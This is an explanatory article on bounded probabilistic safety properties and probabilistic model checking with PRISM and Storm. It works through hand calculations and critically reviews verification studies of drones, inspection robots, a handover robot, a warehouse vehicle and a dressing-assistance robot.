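# Bounded probabilistic safety properties in model-checking studies of robots and autonomous vehicles

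## What is a bounded probabilistic safety property, and how is it computed?

A bounded probabilistic safety property sets a maximum probability that a system will reach a harmful state within a stated number of steps or length of time. An example is "The drone hits something with probability at most 0.001 during its next 200 steps." Engineers check such properties by probabilistic model checking, in which they build a mathematical model of the system that includes chance, and an algorithm computes the probability that the model reaches a harmful state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the field's uses, traces its origins to attempts in the 1980s to prove randomised algorithms correct. People have since applied the method to airbags, pacemakers, satellites and robots.

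The word "safe" is too vague to check on its own. A robot that works near people has some chance of hurting one of them, and a demand for zero risk would rule out nearly every robot. A bounded probabilistic safety property replaces the word with a failure probability, a period over which failures count, and a model that connects the two. People can then argue about each separately. Industrial safety standards already work somewhat like this, through "safety integrity levels" that set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. The computed number describes the model, so it applies to the machine only as far as the model resembles it.

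Kwiatkowska and colleagues count PRISM and Storm among the mature general-purpose tools for this work, and both are open source. Development of PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and the project had more than 400 case studies by 2024, according to its own slides (PRISM, 2024). The current version, PRISM 4.11, was released on 9 October 2026. Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017) at RWTH Aachen University introduced Storm in *A STORM is Coming*. On PRISM's own benchmark suite, Storm completed 361 of 380 tasks and PRISM completed 346. The latest version, Storm 1.14.0, was released in August (Storm, 2026). Storm accepts PRISM's notation for models and properties, so what follows applies to both.

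### A robot at the top of the stairs

Suppose a cleaning robot is working on a landing above a staircase. At each step it is in one of three states: clear of the stairs, at the edge, or fallen. If it is clear, it stays clear in the next step with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to clear with probability 0.6, stays there with probability 0.2, and falls with probability 0.2. Once it has fallen, it stays in that state.

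This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, so how the robot reached the edge doesn't affect what happens next. The modeller also labels states, and a state labelled as harm is a failure state. In this example the failure state is "fallen"; for an aircraft it might be "off the taxiway".

So far the robot has had no decisions to make. Suppose that at the edge it can either back up, with the probabilities just given, or turn on the spot, which leaves it clear with probability 0.5, still at the edge with probability 0.4 and fallen with probability 0.1. With that choice left open, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

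Modellers leave choices open for two reasons, which Parker (2019), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, calls the adversarial view and the control view. In the adversarial view, the open choices represent things the analyst doesn't know or can't influence, and the property must hold for all of them. In the control view, the controller makes the choices, and the analyst looks for a good policy.

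### Writing the property down

The usual language for these properties is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. For the robot on the landing, a bounded safety property in PCTL looks like this:

`P<=0.05 [ F<=3 "fail" ]`

The property `P<=0.05 [ F<=3 "fail" ]` requires the runs of the model that reach a failure state within three steps to have a total probability of at most 0.05. The label `"fail"` marks the failure states, `F` means "eventually", and `<=3` sets the limit of three steps. In the general form, `P<=p [ F<=k "fail" ]`, k is the horizon, the number of steps within which a failure counts, and p is the threshold, the largest failure probability allowed. The word "bounded" refers to the horizon.

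`F` is shorthand for a more general operator, "until". PRISM's manual page *The P operator* explains that `a U<=k b` holds for a run if b becomes true within k steps and a is true at every step before that. Replacing a with "true" removes the condition on the earlier steps and leaves `F<=k b`. The full operator is useful when it matters what happens before b becomes true. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a textbook chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, considers the probability that a robot on a six-cell grid reaches a goal within k steps while avoiding hazards. In PRISM's notation this is roughly `P=? [ !"hazard" U<=k "goal" ]`, where `!` means "not". One minus this probability is not the accident risk, because it also counts runs in which the robot stays in a safe cell for all k steps and so misses the goal.

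The last formula has the form `P=? [ ... ]`, which is a query, so the tool returns a number. A formula such as `P<=0.05 [ ... ]` sets a threshold instead, and the tool returns true or false. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker remark in the chapter that the number is often more interesting, and Parker describes the typical use of the method as studying trends and looking for flaws and anomalies, for which a true or false result is not much help. This is reasonable engineering practice, but it allows a study to report a failure probability to several decimal places without stating what probability would be too high.

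On an MDP, PRISM treats a property with a threshold as true only if it holds under every policy, so `P<=p` means that the worst-case probability, the maximum over all policies, is at most `p`. The queries `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` return the maximum and minimum probabilities.

### Computing it by hand

Write x(s, k) for the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps, starting from state s. Three rules determine it:

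- If s is a failure state, x(s, k) = 1.
- If s is not a failure state and k = 0, then x(s, k) = 0, because no steps remain in which to fail.
- Otherwise x(s, k) is the weighted sum over successors: for each possible next state s′, multiply the probability of moving there by x(s′, k − 1), and add up the results.

The last rule refers to the same quantity with one step fewer, so the computation starts at zero steps and works up. For the robot that always backs up at the edge, the values are:

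| Steps remaining | Clear | Edge | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0638 | 0.2772 | 1 |

With one step left, a robot at the edge falls with probability 0.2, and a robot in the clear can't fall. With two steps left, the robot in the clear falls with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, because it must first move to the edge, which has probability 0.1. With three steps left, its probability of falling is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.042, where 0.24 is the probability of falling from the edge within two steps.

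We can check that figure by adding the probabilities of all the ways to fall within three steps. The robot can go straight to the edge and over (0.02), stay clear of the edge for one extra step first (0.018), or stay at the edge for one extra step before falling (0.004). The total is 0.042. The list is short for three states and three steps, but the number of paths grows very fast with the horizon, and the recursion avoids listing them.

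So `P<=0.05 [ F<=3 "fail" ]` is true for a robot that starts in the clear, but it becomes false if the 3 is changed to a 4.

For the MDP, the third rule computes the weighted sum for each available action, then keeps the largest for `Pmax` or the smallest for `Pmin`. Over three steps from the clear state, the maximum is 0.042, from always backing up, and the minimum is 0.023, from always turning. A property with a threshold of 0.03 therefore fails on the adversarial reading, although a designer who controls the robot could satisfy it by making it always turn.

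With a finite horizon, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, so the best policy may have to take the time left into account. In the textbook chapter's example, the grid robot tries to reach either of two target cells, and its best chance is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three. If it lands in a middle cell with two steps left, it should head east, on a detour that succeeds with probability 0.9. With only one step left, the detour takes too long, so it should go west, where it has a 0.6 chance.

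A drawback of bounded safety properties is that they ignore failures after the horizon. At the end of the three steps, a robot teetering at the edge of the landing counts as just as safe as one in the middle, and minimising the failure probability within the horizon does not favour either position.

### What the horizon does to the number

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever it does. It survives k steps with probability 0.99^k, so the probability that it fails within k steps is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 0.096 for 10 steps, 0.634 for 100 steps, and 1 with no limit on the number of steps. The machine is the same in each case, so a failure probability is close to meaningless without its horizon, the number of steps it covers. To keep the probability of failure within 100 steps to 0.01, the machine would have to fail only about once in 10,000 steps.

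A horizon of k steps also means that the tool makes exactly k passes over the model, each producing the next row of the table. Apart from rounding error, the answer is exact for that model.

Without a horizon, there is no k to count up to, so the recursion becomes a set of equations with the same unknowns on both sides. For the robot that always backs up, the equations are x(clear) = 0.9 x(clear) + 0.1 x(edge) and x(edge) = 0.6 x(clear) + 0.2 x(edge) + 0.2. The only solution is 1 for both, so this robot eventually falls with probability 1.

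A tool can solve such equations directly, but the common approach is value iteration, which updates the values in repeated passes until they barely change. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that most entrants in tool competitions use some variant of it. By default, PRISM stops when the largest relative change between two passes falls below 10^-6, and it reports an error if that hasn't happened after 10,000 passes, according to its *Solution methods and options*.

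However, a value that climbs very slowly can pass this test while it is still far from its limit. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* gives an MDP with only 41 states on which PRISM stopped at about 0.194, when the true probability was 0.5. Interval iteration addresses this by running the iteration twice, once from below and once from above, and stopping only when the two values nearly meet. PRISM offers this as an option, but not as the default. Stopping too early from below would underestimate a failure probability and make the system look safer than it is.

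In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) deliberately show a milder version. They use a children's board game in which players try to gather all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. At its default precision of 10^-6, Storm computes a 0.631 chance of winning under the best play. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, the same query returned 0.582.

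### Where the horizon sits

The bounded examples above all put the horizon in the formula, such as the `<=3` in `F<=3 "fail"`. A modeller can get the same effect by putting the horizon in the model, for example by adding a battery that loses one unit at every step and stopping the robot when the battery is empty. The property can then be written as `F "fail"`, without a step bound. If the robot on the landing has a battery of three units, `P=? [ F "fail" ]` returns 0.042, the same value that `F<=3` returns without the battery. Someone who reads only the formula would think the result covers all time.

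The orchard game is a looser case because the query for the chance of winning has no time limit and the rules set no maximum number of rounds. The game still always ends, after 21 to 22 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose. Volk and colleagues also add a limit to the formula to compute the chance of winning within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40. They have to tell Storm to count rounds rather than steps, because each round takes two steps in their model, one to throw the dice and one to act on the result, so a plain `F<=10` would cover only five rounds.

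The same goes for robots: a step is one transition of the model, and a horizon in steps becomes a length of clock time only once the modeller says how long a step lasts. (Continuous-time models, which PRISM also handles, take a limit such as 6.5 time units directly.)

Some properties have no horizon in either place. Parker's example, `P<0.0001 [ F t ]`, requires the chance of ever reaching state t to be below one in ten thousand. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, a requirement like this can hold only if the system can reach states from which failure is no longer possible, such as docked, landed or switched off. The cleaning robot has no such state, so it would fail every threshold below 1 even if its chance of falling from the edge were one in a billion.

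## What was verified for drones and inspection robots on missions?

Most studies of drones and inspection robots put no time limit in the formula. They don't need one because whatever ends the mission, such as a clock or a list of places to visit, also sets the horizon.

### The Glasgow quadrotor

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) models a four-rotor drone that collects objects in an indoor arena. The drone takes off, checks its systems and searches the floor for objects. When it finds one, it hovers above the object, descends, grabs it and carries it to a deposit site, sometimes dropping it on the way. The drone returns to base when its battery runs low. If a serious fault occurs, it makes an emergency landing, which ends the mission. The mission succeeds if the drone deposits every object within the time limit.

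The PRISM model is an MDP whose nondeterministic choices represent uncertainty about how long each action takes. The drone's controller itself follows fixed rules. In small simulations, grabbing an object took 0.01 seconds, but the model's clock counts whole seconds, so the model allows the grab to take either 0 seconds or 1. The minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies give a range that should contain the true probability.

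A companion paper by Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, prints the properties:

- `Pmin=? [ F "MissionSuccessful" ]` and `Pmax=? [ F "MissionSuccessful" ]`
- `Pmin=? [ F "fault" ]` and `Pmax=? [ F "fault" ]`

Here "fault" marks an actuator failure, in which one rotor loses all thrust. All four are queries, so they have no threshold, and none contains a time limit. The horizon is in the model instead, where the drone can start an action that takes `dt` seconds only if `t+dt < Miss`. Here `t` is the time elapsed and `Miss` is the mission's time limit. Hoffmann and colleagues set the limit at 900 seconds for three objects and 500 seconds for two, but give no reason for either number.

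With three objects, the drone succeeded with probability 0.6787 to 0.7610, missed at least one object with probability 0.1808 to 0.2617, and made an emergency landing with probability 0.0552 to 0.0628. Most failures are missed objects, which harm nobody, so using one minus the success probability as a measure of danger would greatly overstate it. The emergency landing is the outcome closest to harm in these results.

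The probability of running out of time was negligible. The mission nearly always ends for some other reason before the 900-second limit, so the limit has almost no effect on the other figures. The value 0.0628 is therefore the risk of one mission, however long it lasts, not the risk of 900 seconds of flying.

The three-object model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in about eight minutes and checked each property in five to fourteen minutes, whereas 10,000 runs of the detailed simulation would have taken more than two weeks.

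Hoffmann and colleagues also plotted the probability of success by a deadline T for a range of values of T. *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, a later paper by Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues from the same group, writes this query as `Pmin=? [ F success ∧ t≤T ]`. The formula sets the deadline with the clock variable `t`. A plain `F<=500` would limit the number of transitions rather than the time, because one transition in this model can last many seconds.

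### From a fault rate to the risk of a mission

Ireland and colleagues assumed that an actuator fails with probability 0.01 in any 60 seconds. The PRISM model needs a probability per second. If the drone gets through 60 seconds without a fault with probability 0.99, it must get through each single second with probability 0.99^(1/60), so the fault probability per second is

1 − 0.99^(1/60) ≈ 0.0001675.

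The PRISM model uses 0.00018, which Ireland and colleagues describe as in line with their simulations. This is about 7% higher than the exact conversion and gives 0.0107 per 60 seconds, compared with 0.01 in the simulation, so it slightly overstates the risk.

For an action that lasts t seconds, the model uses the fault probability 1 − (1 − pf)^t, where pf is the fault probability per second. A ten-second flight therefore has a fault probability of 1 − 0.99982^10 ≈ 0.0018. Modelling the flight as one transition gives the same fault probability as ten one-second transitions but needs fewer states. The formula assumes that a rotor is as likely to fail in its first minute as in its tenth, so it does not account for wear.

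For probabilities this small, the chance of a fault is roughly the fault rate multiplied by the mission time. With two objects, PRISM computed an expected mission time between 101.3 and 223.7 seconds. Multiplying these times by the rate of 0.00018 per second gives 0.018 and 0.040, close to the range of 0.018 to 0.041 that PRISM computed for an actuator (rotor) fault. For these faults, the model checker is therefore mainly useful for estimating how long the mission lasts.

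Under the same rule, an action that the model allows to take 0 seconds carries no fault risk, and it doesn't advance the clock. Ireland and colleagues note that a policy can then repeat certain actions without using up mission time, which the real drone couldn't do, and they suggest this as one reason why the ranges are so wide. This also weakens the time horizon, because actions that take no time don't count towards it.

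### Checking the range against simulation

Ireland and colleagues ran their detailed simulation 2,000 times, with two objects in random positions and a fixed base and drop site, and compared the results with PRISM's:

| Quantity | PRISM | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of mission success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.8750 |
| Probability of an actuator fault | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
| Mission time in seconds | 101.3 to 223.7 (expected) | 137.2 (average) |

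The PRISM ranges in this table are for two objects. The range of 0.6787 to 0.7610 is for three objects, so the simulated 0.8750 doesn't contradict it.

The paper gives the simulated success rate as "almost 80%" in the text but 0.8750 in the table. The table is almost certainly right. The paper repeats 0.8750 when it compares the simulation with PRISM, and Fraser and colleagues print that figure again without the "almost 80%". A rate of 0.8750 also corresponds to exactly 1,750 of the 2,000 runs.

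All three simulated values fall inside PRISM's ranges. This is somewhat reassuring, but the range for success is 0.23 wide, so a fairly poor model could also have passed. The simulation also supplied the timings for the PRISM model, leaves out wind, and assumes that the drone detects every fault instantly. The agreement shows that simplifying the simulation into the PRISM model introduced little error, but it is much weaker evidence about a real drone.

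The simulated figure of 0.0335 looks odd. At a rate of 0.01 per minute, missions averaging 137.2 seconds should have about 46 actuator faults in 2,000 runs, but 0.0335 corresponds to 67. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, and Ireland and colleagues don't discuss it. Perhaps the average leaves out some of the time during which a fault could occur.

### Letting PRISM choose the policy

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues then used PRISM to find the recharging policy with the shortest expected mission time. In one layout, this policy cut the expected time from 285.8 to 138.0 seconds and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975, compared with the old rule of waiting until the battery is low.

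The failure probability halved, even though the policy wasn't chosen to reduce it, because the mission was shorter and nearly all the risk in the model comes from a constant fault rate. Multiplying the rate of 0.00018 per second by the mission lengths of 285.8 and 138.0 seconds gives 0.051 and 0.025, which match the two failure probabilities.

Fraser and colleagues had PRISM choose the search path as well, which made missions shorter but less successful. They tested this policy in the detailed simulation, with three objects and 4,000 runs. Compared with the fixed sweep, the average mission time fell from 178.4 to 139.1 seconds and actuator faults fell from 3.33% to 2.65% of missions. But the success rate fell from 69.7% to 63.3%, because the drone missed objects more often. Part of the problem was that the MDP behind the policy left out the simulation's random faults, so the drone sometimes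 ended up in a situation for which the policy listed no action. This happened in 332 runs, which Fraser and colleagues counted as failures.

Neither of these papers sets a failure threshold for the policy. Giaquinta and colleagues mention future work on policies that minimise mission time while limiting failure.

### A drone that can fail only by running out of battery

*Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) models a drone that inspects 36 wind turbines spaced 500 metres apart in a six-by-six grid. An inspection takes 15 minutes and a battery charge lasts about 30 minutes in light wind, so the drone has to return to its base repeatedly.

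The model is a Markov chain in which only the wind is random. Before each action the wind may switch between low and high, and high wind drains the battery faster. The battery is more realistic than in most such models because it loses about 0.2% of its capacity at each recharge, and the same action uses more charge when it is nearly empty. In low wind, an inspection takes 3.6 ampere-hours (Ah) from a full battery and 4.5 Ah from a nearly empty one.

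The main property is `P=?[F(s=7)]`, a query with no threshold or time limit. State 7 means that the drone has inspected every turbine and landed. The horizon is one full round of the wind farm, which takes about 78 hours on average in the baseline case, most of it spent recharging. Zhao and colleagues give no separate reason for this horizon, which spans the whole mission they took from an industrial survey project.

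Before it continues, the drone predicts how much charge it would have left after the next inspection. If the answer is below a fixed reserve, it goes back to recharge. Zhao and colleagues compared two reserves, each in steadier and in more changeable wind, for a new 11 Ah battery:

| Reserve | Chance that the wind changes before an action | Probability of success | Expected mission time (minutes) | Expected recharges |
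|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 4,700 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 3,886 | 34.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 7,483 | 72.2 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 5,622 | 53.1 |

The model has 108,688 states with the larger reserve and 117,765 with the smaller. The paper justifies the 30% reserve as a typical value used by NASA, but this is a limit on battery charge, and the paper does not specify an acceptable probability of an empty battery. The time saved by the smaller reserve is slightly overstated because the average includes failed missions, which stop early.

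In Zhao and colleagues' study, a success probability of 1 is strictly the probability of seeing no out-of-battery failure, as they note in a footnote. It does not guarantee safety, because they were studying only the battery and set the probability of every other kind of failure to 0. They suggest that a realistic model would include, for example, a failure probability of 10^-4 for each landing. The drone lands about 44 times in the baseline case, so this alone would lower the success probability from 1 to about 0.996.

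The excluded failures can also affect which reserve looks better. A larger reserve prevents empty batteries by sending the drone home more often, and every trip home adds a landing. At 10^-4 per landing, the added risk is tiny compared with a 9% chance of an empty battery. It would matter if landings were much riskier or if the two reserves had similar battery risks.

Even for the battery alone, the 30% reserve isn't always enough. When Zhao and colleagues varied the battery size, the probability of success dipped between 12 and 13 Ah. A slightly bigger battery lets the drone attempt more on one charge, which can leave it without enough charge to get back. In one failed run with a 12.8 Ah battery, 22 recharges had reduced the capacity to 12.2 Ah, and the wind rose as the drone reached a corner of the farm. The predicted charge after the inspection was just above 30%, so the drone went ahead.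 After the inspection it had 3.7 Ah left, used 3.2 Ah flying back, and didn't have enough to land. Simpler battery models, with constant voltage and no capacity loss, showed no dip.

### A robot that measures radiation

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a ground robot that visits four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. The robot starts in Patrol mode, at full speed. A warning-level reading puts it in Caution mode, where it slows down, and a critical reading puts it in Emergency Retrieval mode, where it stops and waits for help.

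The model is a Markov chain, and the paper prints it in full. Each move takes the robot into a forbidden zone with probability 0.01. Each new reading is critical with probability 0.02 and at warning level with probability 0.08. The paper presents the scenario as an illustration and gives no source for these values. Three of its queries are:

- `P=? [F loc=4]`, the probability that the mission succeeds
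- `P=? [F loc=5]`, the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone
- `P=? [F<=5 loc=4]`, the probability that the mission succeeds within five steps

The forbidden-zone query has no time limit, but the route limits the robot to four moves, so the probability can't exceed 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039. Working through the printed model gives a success probability of about 0.93 and a forbidden-zone probability of about 0.039. In the remaining 3% of missions, the robot stops in Emergency Retrieval mode.

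The third query has a horizon of five in its formula, and Abeywickrama and colleagues give no reason for that number. They describe it as five "navigation steps", but PRISM counts every transition, and in the printed model operator commands and mode changes are transitions too. In Patrol mode with a safe reading, either the robot moves or the operator sends a heading or a speed. PRISM gives the available commands in a Markov chain equal probability, so only about one step in three is a move. The probability of finishing four moves within five steps is therefore about 0.05. It would be 0.93 if all five steps were moves, as the description suggests.

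The separate transitions also affect safety. After a critical reading, there is a one-half chance that the robot makes its next move before it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode. If the switch were immediate, as the paper describes it, the success probability would be about 0.90, because the robot would stop more often.

Abeywickrama and colleagues do set thresholds for the part of the software that controls the modes, but only 0 and 1. For example, `P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]` is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula actually requires that, with probability 1, the robot at some point meets warning-level radiation and is in Caution mode at the same time. In about 66% of missions in this model, the robot meets only safe radiation, so the property is false however well the mode switch works. Such mismatches could easily end up in an assurance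 case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, because the paper also introduces a tool that copies PRISM's formulas and results into one.

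## What was verified for robots that work near people?

The drones in the previous studies mostly lose an object or run out of charge when they fail, but a robot that hands someone a table leg or helps them into a jacket can hurt the person. Several studies of such robots still compute the probability that a task succeeds rather than the probability of an injury or collision. Those that do look at harm use a stand-in, such as a person coming too close.

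### Handing an object to a person

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up an object, holds it out and waits while three sensors check whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. If all three readings are positive, the robot lets go; otherwise it keeps hold.

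The team checked the same requirements with PRISM, in a physics simulation that ran the robot's real control code, and in 100 handovers with ten volunteers. These are the final results:

| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 95% of handovers succeed (1a), or at least 60% (1b) | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| 2. No handover if the person isn't ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
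| 3. Handover if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 4. A decision within a time limit | no result given | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 5. The robot always releases, refuses or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 6. The hand doesn't close when the person is too close | not in the model | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| 7. The robot starts at restricted speed | not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
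| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm/s | not in the model | never arose | 90 of 90 |

The 95% and 60% figures are estimates of acceptable productivity for a hypothetical factory and a laboratory proof of concept, respectively. The other requirements draw on earlier research and on ISO standards for industrial, personal-care and collaborative robots. Requirement 4 does not set a specific time limit, so for the PRISM version the team consulted the robot's users and chose 2.0 seconds, counted from the moment the sensors agree.

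In PRISM's notation, requirement 1a is roughly `P>=0.95 [ F "handoverSuccessful" ]`, which means that a handover may fail with probability at most 0.05. The time limit is in the model, where the robot gives up after 100 seconds. The property covers only task success, so a handover counts as failed whether the robot cautiously keeps hold of the object or drops it on someone.

At first the three methods gave very different results. PRISM gave a success probability of 99.9995%, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded, because the object kept slipping out of the simulated hand. The PRISM model did not include slipping. The real robot lost its grip in only 3 of 100 trials, so the simulation was wrong too. In the handovers with volunteers, 12 failed. The robot lost its grip in two of these, missed a gentle pull in seven and lost track of the hand's location in three.

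Webster and colleagues then put the observed sensor error rates into PRISM, and the success probability hardly changed. The modelled robot could reread its sensors until the time-out, so a wrong reading delayed it by only a fraction of a second. However, the error rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. When the team limited the model to one reading per sensor, the success probability fell to 90.0%. Adding grip failures lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations lowered it to 88.0%.

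That last figure is just a product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the volunteer experiments, so it's unsurprising that the product matches the 88% observed there. The team had also tuned the simulation to the same data. Webster and colleagues report that the methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but 100 trials can't determine a success rate that precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot misses the 95% target and meets the 60% one.

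Reconciling the methods was more informative than their final agreement because it exposed a missing failure mode and confusion about what a rate referred to. The team did this only for requirement 1. The simulation scored perfectly on requirement 3 because "ready" was defined in its monitor as "the sensors report ready", so the monitor couldn't detect a sensor error.

Requirements 6 to 8, which concern contact, were not checked in PRISM because the model contains no distances or speeds. Of these three, the real robot did worst on requirement 7, breaking its speed limit in 20 of 98 tests, apparently while resetting its pose. (The paper's text mentions 78 violations, but its table shows that 78 tests passed.) PRISM's 100% result for requirement 2 shows almost nothing, because the model had no way to break the rule. The modelled person is always ready, and the modelled sensors never report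 readiness falsely.

### A deadline for reacting

The two-second limit in requirement 4 is a deadline for a desired event, not a period over which failures are counted. An earlier study, *Towards Verifying Safety Properties of Real-Time Probabilistic Systems* (Han, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014), also relies on a deadline. Its example is a robot that crosses a factory hall at up to 10 metres per second while sensors check for people. The robot system has at most 0.5 seconds in total to detect a person, decide what to do and start braking.

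Han and colleagues' simulations showed that a reaction within 0.46 seconds avoids a collision, even with someone running towards the robot. They therefore used PRISM to compute `P=? [ F<=4600 "target" ]`, where one time unit is 0.0001 seconds and "target" means that the robot has reacted. The probability was 99.99874%, so the robot reacts too late about once in 80,000 times. They thought this wasn't good enough, given how severe a collision could be.

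They accepted the design anyway, because the impact speed would be at most 0.625 metres per second even if the reaction took the full 0.5 seconds. They based this decision on the severity of a collision and relied little on the PRISM result. They also put the risk of hitting a running person at no more than 5 × 10^-14, but don't explain how this fits with a 1 in 80,000 chance of missing the 0.46-second limit. Both figures are based on typical delays rather than those of an existing system.

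### A warehouse vehicle and its next nine steps

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the textbook form of a bounded safety property. The vehicle patrols a warehouse with automatic doors, shelves, workers and other robots. Four yes/no questions describe its surroundings: is it passing through a door, is there a static obstacle in its path, is a human present, and is another robot present? Each of the 16 possible combinations of answers is a state of a Markov chain, which also has a "fail" state that it cannot leave.

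At each step the vehicle stays in its situation, moves to another or fails. With nothing around (situation 1), it stays there with probability 0.85. Another robot appears with probability 0.05, a human appears with probability 0.03, and the vehicle enters a doorway with probability 0.06. The remaining 0.01 is failure. The first three situations compare as follows:

| Current situation | Stays | Moves to another situation | Fails |
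|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing around | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 2: another robot | 0.85 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| 3: a human | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

For each starting situation, the team ran the query `P=? [ F<10 "fail" ]`. The horizon is nine steps because the query uses `<` rather than `<=`. The paper gives no reason for this horizon.

| Starting situation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 2: another robot | 0.439 |
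| 6: obstacle, another robot | 0.418 |
| 3: human | 0.370 |
| 10: door, another robot | 0.365 |
| 11: door, human | 0.291 |
| 5: obstacle | 0.276 |
| 9: door | 0.232 |
| 4: human, another robot | 0.220 |
| 1: nothing around | 0.201 |
| 12: door, human, another robot | 0.180 |
| 7: obstacle, human | 0.163 |
| 8: obstacle, human, another robot | 0.112 |

Most of the top figure can be worked out by hand. Suppose the vehicle starts next to another robot and stays in that situation until it fails. It fails at the first step with probability 0.076, at the second with probability 0.85 × 0.076, at the third with probability 0.85² × 0.076, and so on. Over nine steps these add up to

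0.076 × (1 − 0.85^9) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.389.

Adding the runs that also pass through situations 1 and 3 raises this to 0.410. The other 0.029 comes from runs that visit the remaining situations.

The model is based on requirements that the vehicle keep a minimum distance from static objects, keep a larger stopping distance from people and other moving things, and slow down in doorways. The paper gives both distances as symbols, without values. The model merges every failure into one state, so a scraped shelf counts the same as an injured worker. Proma and colleagues note that a modeller could add separate failure states. Without them, nobody can work out the risk to people from the 0.439, and the two riskiest starting situations contain no human.

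The probabilities also look illustrative, so I would trust the method here but none of the numbers. The paper attributes them to system tests but doesn't report the number of test runs or collisions, and it calls the case study a preliminary assessment. Most of the values are round. A human appears with probability 0.03 when nothing else is around and 0.003 when another robot is, and the paper doesn't explain the tenfold drop. Even more strangely, a vehicle facing an obstacle, a human and another robot all at once has a failure probability of 0.112, the lowest of the twelve and about half that of a vehicle with nothing around it.

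The paper doesn't state how long a step lasts, either. A vehicle in situation 2 stays there for 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 steps on average. If another robot typically remained nearby for 20 seconds, which is a guess, a step would last about three seconds and the horizon would be a little under half a minute.

The results cover only twelve situations because the team assumed that tests had never produced the last four, in which the vehicle meets a static obstacle while passing through a door. Leaving these out sets their probability to zero rather than marking it as unknown, so the modelled vehicle can never find a pallet in a doorway, even though the hazard analysis had identified doorways as critical. The team acknowledges that testing can miss rare and dangerous situations.

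The error depends on how often the missing situations occur. If the vehicle had at most a 1% chance of entering one at each step, the chance of entering any within nine steps would be at most 1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 0.086. The computed failure probabilities could then be off by up to that amount. An error of that size hardly matters for a result of 0.439, but it would be far larger than the target failure probability of a vehicle meant to fail once in a million runs.

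The team suggests changing the vehicle if the largest failure probability exceeds "the defined threshold", but doesn't define one.

### A robot that helps someone dress

The warehouse study ran PRISM once, before deployment. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) want a robot to keep checking its properties while it puts a jacket on someone. Running a model checker repeatedly could be too slow, so they use parametric model checking, which leaves some probabilities as variables and computes a formula in advance.

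If the cleaning robot on the landing moves to the edge with probability p and falls from the edge with probability q, its probability of falling within two steps is p × q. To update this result, the robot only needs to put its latest estimates of p and q into the formula.

The dressing robot forms its estimates by combining an initial guess with its observations, giving recent ones more weight. After k observations, the guess has weight c/(c + k), where c is a constant. With c = 10, for example, the guess still makes up a quarter of the estimate after 30 observations. If the estimated risk crosses a limit, the robot slows down, becomes more compliant or stops.

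The danger in the model is a snagged garment. The robot may notice a snag and ask the person for help or free the garment itself, and if that fails it aborts. The worst event is a snag that gets worse without the robot noticing. A separate low-level controller slows the robot when the person reports pain, but the Markov chain has no state for pain or injury. The main requirements are:

- `P<0.1 [ F s=8 ]`: the robot aborts with probability below 0.1.
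- `P>0.9 [ F s=3 ]`: it finishes dressing the person with probability above 0.9.
- `P>0.95 [ F<=MAX_TIME_TRAJ s=3 ]`: it finishes within the planned time with probability above 0.95.
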